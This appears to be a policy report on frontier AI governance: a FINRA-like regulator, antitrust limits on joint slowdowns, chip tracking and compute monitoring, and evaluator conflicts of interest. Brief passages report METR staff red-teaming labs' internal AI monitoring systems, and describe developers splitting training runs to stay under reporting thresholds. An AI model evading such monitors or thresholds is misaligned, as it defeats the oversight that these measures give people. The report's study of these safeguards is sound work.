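The proposal was well timed. In June the government had used export controls that led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed one of its own at the government's request. Neither company thought the restrictions were proportionate. Hassabis had also spent months briefing the administration and the heads of rival labs before he published. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who usually opposes anything like licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. The companies facing regulation may agree on the plan because it is sensible, or because they expect it to constrain them little.

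Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile helped develop a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says the new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. Technology companies and Wall Street would have a larger role in setting safety standards. The plan didn't settle how the regulator would raise money, what tests it would use or what the SEC would do.

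Bringing in Wall Street might make the standards stricter, because banks are obvious targets for AI-assisted cyberattacks. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering going public, and banks earn fees from public offerings. The SEC would also be a weak supervisor. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) notes that the SEC has unmatched experience with SROs but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for biological or cyber threats. He would build the supervisor out of CAISI instead.

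The administration drafted an executive order to create an SRO for frontier developers and circulated it internally, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The White House has since reached its voluntary accord with six companies. Their pledge to adopt minimum internal standards seems to leave much of the standard-writing to them. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that both standard-setting and auditing should be independent, and opposes a regulator controlled by the White House.

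### How FINRA works

FINRA oversees more than 3,200 brokerage firms and 630,000 registered individuals. Membership is mandatory, and the industry funds FINRA. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and punishes violations. The SEC supervises it and can add to, change or delete its rules. A firm that loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Thomas reports that the board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and that a public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm.

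Brokers policed themselves long before FINRA existed. *Between Contract and Command*, an article in the Wayne Law Review, explains that this was partly in their interest, because customers who couldn't tell honest brokers from dishonest ones were reluctant to pay high fees. Reputable brokers therefore wanted rules that protected investors. But the article also finds that self-policing let established firms impose costs on smaller ones and lobby for barriers to entry, so the same rules could both protect investors and favor established firms.

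Most complaints about FINRA today are that it is too lenient. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. However, SLCG advises securities litigation firms, which benefit when brokers look bad, and one year is a short test. Still, Bennett had firsthand knowledge of the system, and the leniency he describes is what one would expect from a regulator funded by its members.

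An AI version of FINRA would depend more on its members than FINRA does. If six labs funded it equally, each would supply a sixth of its budget, so one lab's threat to leave a voluntary scheme could be a crisis. Thomas expects the labs to police one another, because some company will always gain from strict enforcement of a rule that its competitors find harder to meet. That may happen, but with so few members, each lab also knows it could be investigated next, so they might all prefer a less active regulator.

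### Speed, pay and independence

The argument for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) rests largely on the government's weaknesses. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, supports an SRO because models change much faster than federal agencies normally write rules. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay civil servants.

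Thomas also thinks an SRO could be more independent of politics. Presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but they couldn't remove the board of a private nonprofit. He admits that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same money, speed and expertise, but says it has never done so. This is a good practical argument for an SRO, though it depends on Congress also being willing to create a strong supervisor.

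His design would close several routes to capture. Labs would elect the industry governors together, so no company would have a seat of its own, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. The supervisor would control the membership threshold. It could also order the SRO to propose a rule by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. Funding would come from a levy on compute providers, who would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its share.

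The weak part is how Thomas would choose the independent governors. A candidate would need majority support from the sitting independents and, separately, from the industry governors. He wants people the industry respects, but this rule gives the industry a veto over the members who are supposed to restrain it. Six labs' representatives could reject every candidate with a record of strict enforcement and never lose a vote on the board. The supervisor's veto wouldn't help, because it could only remove candidates the industry had already accepted. Industry governors should be able to comment on candidates but not block them.

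Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) accepts in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* that an SRO could be part of AI regulation, but he objects to making it the main regulator. He worries that this would lock in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. His objection is persuasive where a standard decides how much danger the public must accept. An engineer at a lab may know the best way to measure whether a model helps with a biological weapon, but that doesn't qualify the lab to decide how much help is tolerable. Congress or a public agency should set that limit, and an SRO could write the measurement procedures.

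There is also a legal objection. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA is unconstitutional, so a copy of it would be too. Thomas argues more narrowly that a private body's rules can't take effect without government approval, and he would also give the supervisor its own power to enforce them. A statute with both features would be more likely to survive a legal challenge and would come close to the active supervision that the dental board lacked.

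### Separating three jobs

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, soon after Hassabis's proposal, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose dividing the work instead of trying to perfect a single board. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI advisor at the federal standards institute that houses CAISI. They doubt that a majority of public governors is enough, because those governors can develop their own conflicts of interest over time and the board can drift from the public's priorities.

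One group would write the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and AI companies could not fund this work. They would instead fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that builds benchmarks. Independent institutions would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing the RAND Corporation, which has experience with classified research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Companies would have to commit funding and model access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

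The split is affordable because writing specifications costs much less than testing models at scale. Fifty specialists on Thomas's $1 million salaries would cost $50 million a year. The industry would still pay for the large-scale testing, but it couldn't respond to a definition of "safe" it disliked by cutting its writers' budget. Their funding would have to be neutral in practice, which rules out a foundation whose donors own shares in a lab.

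But M&M didn't need to fund the boiler committee to control its answer, because it had an employee on the subcommittee and a friendly chairman. A ban on industry money would have left both in place, so the specification writers also need strict rules about past and future employment, and about who may answer questions. Companies could also influence enforcement through the shared tools. If they built tools that could test a model only with its safeguards on, nobody could enforce a specification that required tests with the safeguards off. The specification writers should therefore decide what the tools must be able to do.

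Nguyen and colleagues also recommend continuous monitoring and the certification of a developer's processes, because a test of one model on one day soon goes out of date. They are probably right about the science, but process standards can reward a company for having a large compliance department. The specifications should therefore let a small developer show the same result with less paperwork. Nguyen and colleagues' division of labor is a better starting point than Hassabis's single body, because a company that gained influence over the tools or the evaluators wouldn't automatically control the definition of safety.

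### Antitrust relief for a joint slowdown

Hassabis would let his standards body coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough. The labs have a good safety reason to want this, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. But an agreement among competitors to delay their products is a classic antitrust problem.

On September 12, the leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). By September 21, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google faced an antitrust suit accusing them of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs will need to prove an agreement, because each company is free to slow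 down on its own, even after reading that its competitors would like to do the same.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so they could slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law leaves room for genuine safety cooperation or agencies need to issue clearer guidance.

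Whether AI labs need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety depends on what they want to do together. Sharing a newly discovered way to break a model's safeguards, or a better method of testing for deception, does little to restrict competition, so clearer guidance would probably be enough. Agreeing on release dates or limits on training compute restricts competition more, because those decisions determine what customers can buy. A broad exemption would cover both kinds of cooperation and give the labs protection that most safety work doesn't need.

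Thomas suggests a quicker route, in which the president would use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust liability. The developers could then form an early version of the SRO before Congress acted. Thomas sees an incentive for them to join, because they could set norms that would probably last. A company that starts two years later would have reason to worry, since it would have had no part in setting those norms.

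If Congress allows joint slowdowns, it could borrow the conditions from the dental case. An official with no stake in the market would review the terms of each agreement and could change or reject them. The labs would have no protection until that official approved the agreement in writing. Each approval should expire after a few months unless the official renews it. The agreement should bind only the companies that sign it, so the leading labs can't impose their pace on a newcomer.

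Under the Noerr doctrine, the labs can lawfully and jointly ask Congress to impose a slowdown on everyone. But in *Allied Tube* the Supreme Court warned that competitors can't fix a price among themselves and claim immunity because they plan to propose it to a regulator. By the same reasoning, the labs couldn't agree on a pause and later defend it as a proposal for the law they wanted.

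## Cloud providers and chipmakers as monitors

A data centre's operator can see a large training run that the developer hasn't reported, and can cut that developer off. Two papers from early 2024 based a plan for regulation on these abilities. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, argued that compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and only a few companies make the best ones. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Fist and colleagues, proposed giving compute providers a role like the one banks play against money laundering. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records on large customers, check customers' claims about their work, and deny chips to those that break the rules.

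### Customer checks, run reports and chip tracking

Monitoring would start by requiring anyone who rents enough chips for a frontier training run to show who they are and who ultimately owns their organization. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI began to require this for foreign customers. It also told developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as Caputo notes, and no federal law now requires providers to report when an American customer is training a frontier model.

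Export controls have brought back identity checks, for the narrower purpose of keeping American chips from Chinese companies. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register lets some chips go to China if the buyer screens its remote users. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the checks to data centres outside China that rent compute to Chinese companies. Chips going to such a data centre need a licence if it supplies those companies with a "significant" volume of compute, and data centres and exporters must investigate who owns their customers. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million points on the official scale of processing performance. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach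 the threshold, far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

The November rule also treats competing providers differently. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies with American headquarters are excluded if the exporter reports the shipment. Microsoft could therefore stock a data centre in Malaysia without a licence while a Malaysian competitor waited for one. One argument for the exclusion is security, since Washington can punish an American parent company more easily. The exclusion doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture without evidence that American providers sought it, but those providers have a clear reason to defend it.

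Chip tracking asks where the hardware is. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip can be no farther away than

200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 kilometres of that server and therefore not in Shenzhen. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

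The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. An amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the Commerce Department a year to impose them. The Senate version allows 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, and also orders a study of hardware that resists tampering or verifies what work a chip is doing. The department could later make such hardware compulsory. On December 3, 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a set of chip measures for the annual defence bill (Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

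A chip could also limit its own use, for instance by working only with a current licence. The Chip Security Act does not require such limits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Opponents still worry about new security holes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the tracking hardware with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in route for government access, in which a researcher found a major flaw.

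Congress has had trouble learning whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia representatives had told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that they could do it. The evidence is Foster's account of the conversations, which produced nothing in writing. If he is right, the association's statement hid what Nvidia knew, which is the kind of control over information that experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared. The bill as drafted also let companies attest to a chip's location instead of using timed signals, so a company that disliked tracking could press officials to accept its word.

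Nvidia said on November 30 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that buy its chips and rent them out, to run its free tracking program, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The program already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and signal delay to locate them (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best, and says Nvidia gave no start date. The company will also send inspectors to data centres (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). Its new compliance chief will report to the chief executive and the board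 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*), so the head of the monitoring effort will answer to the company that sells the chips.

### What a monitor learns

A provider can estimate the size of a training run from the bill. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer gets 40% of that speed in practice, a share known as utilisation. The total is

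100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours because it charges for them, and the chip's speed is public. It has to guess only the utilisation. If utilisation is between 30% and 50%, the total is between 2.3 and 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations, a range narrow enough for a competitor to use in its planning.

The assumed chip speed also matters. Heim and colleagues estimated that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. If each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, 38,000 would be enough for the same duration and utilisation. An official enforcing a threshold would need to publish which figures to use, or two providers could report different totals for the same run.

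A customer's bill gives an upper limit on the computing power used to train any one model, because the customer may have trained several smaller models or left some chips idle. To find out how the chips were used, a provider has to look at more detailed records, and a competitor can learn something from each of these too.

| Record | What an official could check | What a competitor could infer |
|---|---|---|
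| Chips and hours billed | Whether a run could have crossed a threshold | The budget, and roughly when a new model will be ready |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Whether the customer is training a model or serving users | When training ends, and how often it breaks down |
| Activity inside each chip | How much computing took place | How efficient the developer's methods are |
| Code and data | What the developer trained on and which tests it ran | Trade secrets |

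Providers already collect the first two kinds of record, and some collect the third. They can't normally see a customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues report that automatic classifiers have told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy in research settings, though real data centres are more varied. Even 95% may be too low, because a provider that classified the work of 40 large customers every week would get about two wrong each time. One of its employees would then have to decide which doubtful cases to report.

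Officials will probably want more records over time. Caputo argues that developers are getting more of their gains from methods other than the initial training run, such as letting a model reason for longer when it answers. To track these gains, officials will need to know how much compute a developer uses to serve its customers. That figure is even more useful to a competitor than the size of a training run, because it rises and falls with sales.

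### Monitors with a stake in the result

Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the largest sellers of compute. All three build their own models and have invested in competing labs, though the size of their stakes changes with new funding rounds. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after its October 2025 restructuring. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, according to court filings from earlier that year, and Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion.

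In January 2025, the staff of the Federal Trade Commission published a study of three of these partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity, shares of revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The labs had to spend much of the investment on those companies' cloud services. The staff found that the partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked, and could make it harder for a lab to switch providers. They identified these as risks to competition but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

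These ties could make a monitor too lenient or too strict. An investor loses money if officials halt its partner's model, so it has a reason to overlook a violation. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the provider and the developer are partners or the same company. The same investor gains if officials halt an unrelated lab, so it has a reason to be too strict with that lab.

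### Four possible abuses

The simplest abuse is for a provider to use a competitor's records. If a provider's own lab learned that a customer's training run would finish in March, it could move its launch to February. The FTC study supports the claim that cloud partners can obtain such information, but no case of a provider misusing a lab's compute records seems to be public. In a similar case in online retail, the European Commission objected in 2020 that Amazon was using non-public data about independent sellers to guide its own retail business. Amazon promised in 2022 to stop, and the Commission closed the case without finding that Amazon had broken the law.

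Selective reporting is hypothetical because nobody has a duty to report yet, but it would be hard to catch. A provider could describe its own lab's run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations as four research projects of under 8 × 10²⁵ each, all below a 10²⁶ threshold, and report a customer's identical run as a single project. Each description might be defensible by itself, and officials would notice the difference only if they saw the records for both runs.

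Suppliers in the AI industry have already refused service for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the coding startup Windsurf's direct access to its models after reports that OpenAI would buy it, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell the models to OpenAI. There is less evidence that chip suppliers act this way. In 2024 the head of Groq, a competing chip designer, said that customers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it heard they were talking to other suppliers, but Groq had an obvious interest in the claim. Faisal, citing The Information, writes that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for their customer lists and each customer's needs before it allocates chips, and can take chips back if a data centre runs late. Nvidia declined to comment.

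Export controls give Nvidia a good reason to want those lists. The lists would also show Nvidia which labs are growing and which neoclouds depend on customers it would rather serve through another company. So far there is no evidence that a supplier has used a safety check as a pretext to delay a competitor. A monitoring law would give suppliers that pretext, and even a month's delay over an identity check would do real damage.

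The last abuse is a technical standard that suits one maker's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies in the region must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. If the Commerce Department wrote its location rule around the data that Fleet Intelligence collects, AMD or a new chip designer might have to redesign a product that could already prove its location another way. This is hypothetical too, but companies are lobbying over the rule's contents. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urges Congress to make location verification, which GeoComply sells, central to export controls.

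### AT&T and the foreign attachment

The American telephone system also combined a real technical risk with a monitor that had something to sell. For decades, AT&T's terms of service forbade customers to attach any device that AT&T had not supplied. The company argued that outside equipment could damage the network or injure its repair workers. It also owned Western Electric, which made the approved equipment.

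AT&T applied the rule even to the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sided with AT&T, but in 1956 a federal appeals court ruled that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that benefited them privately without harming the public.

The Carterfone went further by connecting telephone calls to two-way radios. A caller's handset sat in a cradle, so there was no electrical connection. In 1968 the FCC found that the device did no harm and struck down AT&T's ban as unreasonable. It also called the ban discriminatory, because AT&T allowed its own connecting equipment to do similar work. Telephone companies could still propose reasonable standards to protect the network.

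AT&T used that permission to keep an advantage. It accepted outside devices but required customers to connect many of them through a protective unit, which they had to rent from the telephone company. Customers who bought AT&T's own equipment didn't need one. In 1970 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that careless connections could harm the network. It judged the protective units acceptable, but thought a programme of standards and certification would work too.

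The FCC chose certification in 1975. Its registration rules defined harm narrowly, as electrical danger to workers, damage to equipment, faulty billing, or worse service for other people. A manufacturer could register a device and sell it for direct connection if tests showed that it stayed within the limits. The rules later covered the telephone companies' new equipment too. After court challenges, the programme took full effect in the late 1970s, two decades after the Hush-A-Phone ruling.

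Like AT&T's protective unit, Nvidia's tracking program addresses a real danger with equipment the incumbent controls. The FCC's solution would work well here too. The Commerce Department could specify the result, such as proof that a chip is within a certain distance of its declared site, and let any maker meet it by any method that passed a public test. The comparison is weaker for judging how customers use their chips, because engineers could measure a dangerous voltage much more exactly than anyone can recognise a dangerous training run.

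### What each remedy leaves exposed

One remedy is for providers to tell officials only that a customer has crossed the threshold, not the size of the run. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Reporting less protects the customer from leaks in the government, but the provider still knows everything its billing records reveal. It also makes it easier to split a run. A developer could divide 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations among four providers, none of which would see 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues expected splitting to be impractical because a next-generation model would need more than ten providers, but that holds only while each new generation uses at least ten times the threshold.

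If a provider sent its reports straight to a government office rather than through an industry body, other developers wouldn't see them. Officials could then compare how the provider treated its own lab and its customers. But the office would hold a complete picture of the industry's training plans, which a departing official could take to a new employer. The provider would also still decide what went into the reports, unless officials could check them against meters the provider couldn't alter.

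A firewall inside the company would bar the staff who handle monitoring from sharing records with the staff who build models or manage investments. Under a similar rule in American telephone law, a carrier that receives another carrier's confidential information to provide a service may use it only for that service, and not for its own marketing. Such a rule imposes little burden and is worth having, but it is hard to enforce. The chief executive oversees both groups, and the most valuable secret may be a single date, which anyone can remember. If a lab used that date to bring its own launch forward by a month, there would be no proof of why it did so.

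A duty of equal treatment would aim to stop a provider from delaying or refusing service to outside labs. The provider would have to offer them the same delivery times, contract terms and reporting triggers as its own lab, which would count as a customer. Officials could require it to publish average waiting times. But a provider short of chips can always find a plausible reason to serve one order before another, since no two large clusters are alike. The duty would be most useful for safety checks, which can have a fixed deadline, and least useful for price.

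A neutral data holder would detect developers that split their use among providers to stay under the threshold. Each provider would send its records to an independent body, which would add up each developer's use across the whole market and alert officials when the total crossed the threshold. Providers wouldn't see one another's figures, so they could avoid the antitrust problem that Heim and colleagues foresee if providers share customer information directly. The telephone industry also offers a model for this. The FCC requires the administrator of telephone numbers to be independent of the carriers, and treats a 10% ownership stake as disqualifying. In 1999 Lockheed Martin sold the unit that administered the numbers after moving to buy a satellite company. Under the same limit, neither Microsoft nor Google could have run a data holder for AI in 2025. The holder would still depend on the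 records providers chose to send, and would be an attractive target for hackers.

Cryptographic methods could let a developer prove facts about its training without handing over the records. In one approach, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used in each interval. A verifier repeats the training for a few randomly chosen intervals and checks that each result matches the next saved copy. If the developer divided a run into 1,000 intervals and faked 100 of them, a verifier that repeated 20 would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching at least one fake. But repeating 2% of the example run would occupy 2,000 chips for 90 days, and the verifier would probably have to rent them from a compute provider. The published version that Heim and colleagues cite also requires the developer to show the verifier sensitive data.

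Another approach uses a sealed area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, which can certify one fact and keep the rest hidden. It might confirm that a run used a certain dataset, or that the developer carried out a required test. Nvidia's H100 and server processors from AMD and Intel have this feature. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged these methods largely unproven for verifying training. Using them would shift some power from cloud companies to chipmakers, because a verifier has to trust whoever designed the chip and issued its keys. Google designs its own AI chips, so it could end up certifying its own training.

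Both kinds of proof can establish what happened on the chips a developer submits for checking, but not that the developer has no other chips. Ruling out other chips requires counting the hardware. Heim and colleagues support a registry in which sellers report every transfer of an advanced chip, which officials could compare with the chips each data centre declares.

The hardest case is a developer that trains in its own data centres, as Google does. No outside company bills it for computing power, so a law that relied on cloud providers would monitor Google's smaller competitors more closely than Google. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, protect whistleblowers and consider direct inspection. Congress should put inspection first, because sending officials into the data centres of developers that own them, and relying on billing records for everybody else, would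 at least give the closest scrutiny to the companies that have the most to hide and are able to hide it.

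## What inspectors and contractors learn about rival companies

Officials who inspect a developer's data centre, and evaluators who test its models before release, learn far more about the developer than a cloud provider can infer from billing records. A regime that tested every frontier model would concentrate the leading developers' secrets in a few offices, where some staff would have worked for one developer or would hope to join another.

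### What a test reveals

When a developer books a test, the evaluator learns roughly when the model will come out. The results show what the model can do and where it fails. Evaluators may also see checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and can work out from them which stage of training produced an improvement. OpenAI has shared early checkpoints with outside testers since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*.

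Evaluators now see much more than that. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, was due to start six weeks of work inside OpenAI in December 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what its staff may examine, including at least one model only OpenAI uses, transcripts from earlier training runs, and raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). OpenAI hides that reasoning from customers partly because a competitor could train its own model to imitate it.

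Evaluators also learn how to get past a developer's defences. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. Later, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. One small organization has therefore known about weaknesses at two competing labs.

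Several proposals, including Hassabis's, would give testers a model up to 30 days before release. To see what that notice could be worth, suppose a developer earns $1 billion a month. A competitor's better model will take 10% of those sales from March 31 until the developer releases a comparable model on May 30, costing it about $200 million. If the developer hears about the competitor's model on March 1 and brings its own release forward by a month, it saves about $100 million. Even if it can't release sooner, it can spend March offering its biggest customers discounts on year-long contracts.

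The notice is worth less if the industry already expects the release, and AI launches are often rumoured weeks ahead, but rumours rarely include test results. News that a competitor's model is disappointing would also be useful, because the developer could then keep its prices where they are.

Training methods stay valuable for longer than dates, and they are easier to give away by accident. An evaluator who has seen an expensive method fail at one lab might steer another lab they advise away from it, without handing over a document or even noticing the breach. An evaluator's investors could learn secrets from its reports to them, and a lab that hires an evaluator's staff also gets what they remember. No case of an evaluator passing one AI developer's secrets to another seems to be public, but such a leak would leave little evidence.

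Hackers could also steal the information. Nguyen and colleagues expect a body with early access to every lab's models to become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

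### Three conflicts from procurement law

The US government has a similar problem with contractors that advise an agency and also want its business. In 1995 the General Accounting Office, which hears complaints about federal contract awards, ruled on a military health contract. A company that had helped evaluate the bids belonged to the same corporate group as a subcontractor on the winning bid. The ruling sorted such conflicts into three categories that lawyers still use.

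**Unequal access to information** arises when a company's government work gives it non-public information that would help it win a later contract. The equivalent in AI is an evaluator that learns one developer's secrets while it has ties to another. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is one of four organizations that OpenAI chose in November 2026 to work on its premises. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a report that OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire reportedly refused. None of this is evidence of a leak, but a lab's closest competitor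 could be an investor in its evaluator.

**Biased ground rules** arise when a company helps write the specification for a contract and can skew it in its own favour. An AI lab that supplied the test infrastructure would be in that position. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that frontier companies lend engineers to build shared testing tools, because few people outside the labs have the skills. As with the early tests in Hassabis's plan, a borrowed engineer might unintentionally build a tool that suits their own lab, and would return to that lab knowing what the tests check for.

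Labs can set ground rules for outside assessors without lending staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for these assessors in September. One principle is that the company gets time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, which is sensible and common practice among security researchers. But if assessors limit their work to the four areas, OpenAI will have chosen what they leave out.

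**Impaired objectivity** arises when a company would have to judge its own work or that of a business it has ties to. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks, contributed to the safety documentation for its GPT-4o model, and later coauthored a Transluce report evaluating the model. In another case, a METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company. METR disclosed the talks but answered "No" to a checklist question about whether evaluators simultaneously work for the developer or a competitor. The checklist comes from AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, and has no questions about recent jobs or pending offers. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

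A barrier between teams can solve the problem of unequal access to information, because a company can't exploit information that its bidding team never receives. The accounting office has refused to accept barriers as a remedy for impaired objectivity, because the whole company profits from a favourable assessment no matter which employee writes it. In that case, the company has to give up one of the two jobs, or the agency has to assign the assessment to someone else.

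These rules apply to government contractors, so they wouldn't automatically cover an evaluator that a developer hires. The July FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives would fill part of the gap. An applicant for an IVO licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, under conflict rules that the Commerce Department would write. The requirements for the yearly compliance audit are looser. A developer couldn't hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, but that clause wouldn't stop it from hiring one that a competitor partly owns. The auditor would only have to disclose the conflicts of the people who worked on the audit. Because the clause protects the audit's result but not the audited company's secrets, Congress should extend the ban to financial ties with any frontier developer.

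### How arms-control inspectors keep secrets

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. The convention's confidentiality annex requires the inspecting organization to request only the information it needs and to share it only with staff who need it for their work. Inspectors' reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Staff sign secrecy agreements that remain in force for five years after they leave. A country gets at least 30 days' notice before a new employee is cleared to see confidential information about its sites.

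The treaty also lets one member demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. The inspected country can use managed access, a set of methods for letting inspectors check one thing without seeing everything else. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It can also restrict chemical analysis to whether a sample contains substances on the treaty's lists, so the inspectors learn whether a plant is making nerve gas but not how it makes a commercial pesticide. A country that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way.

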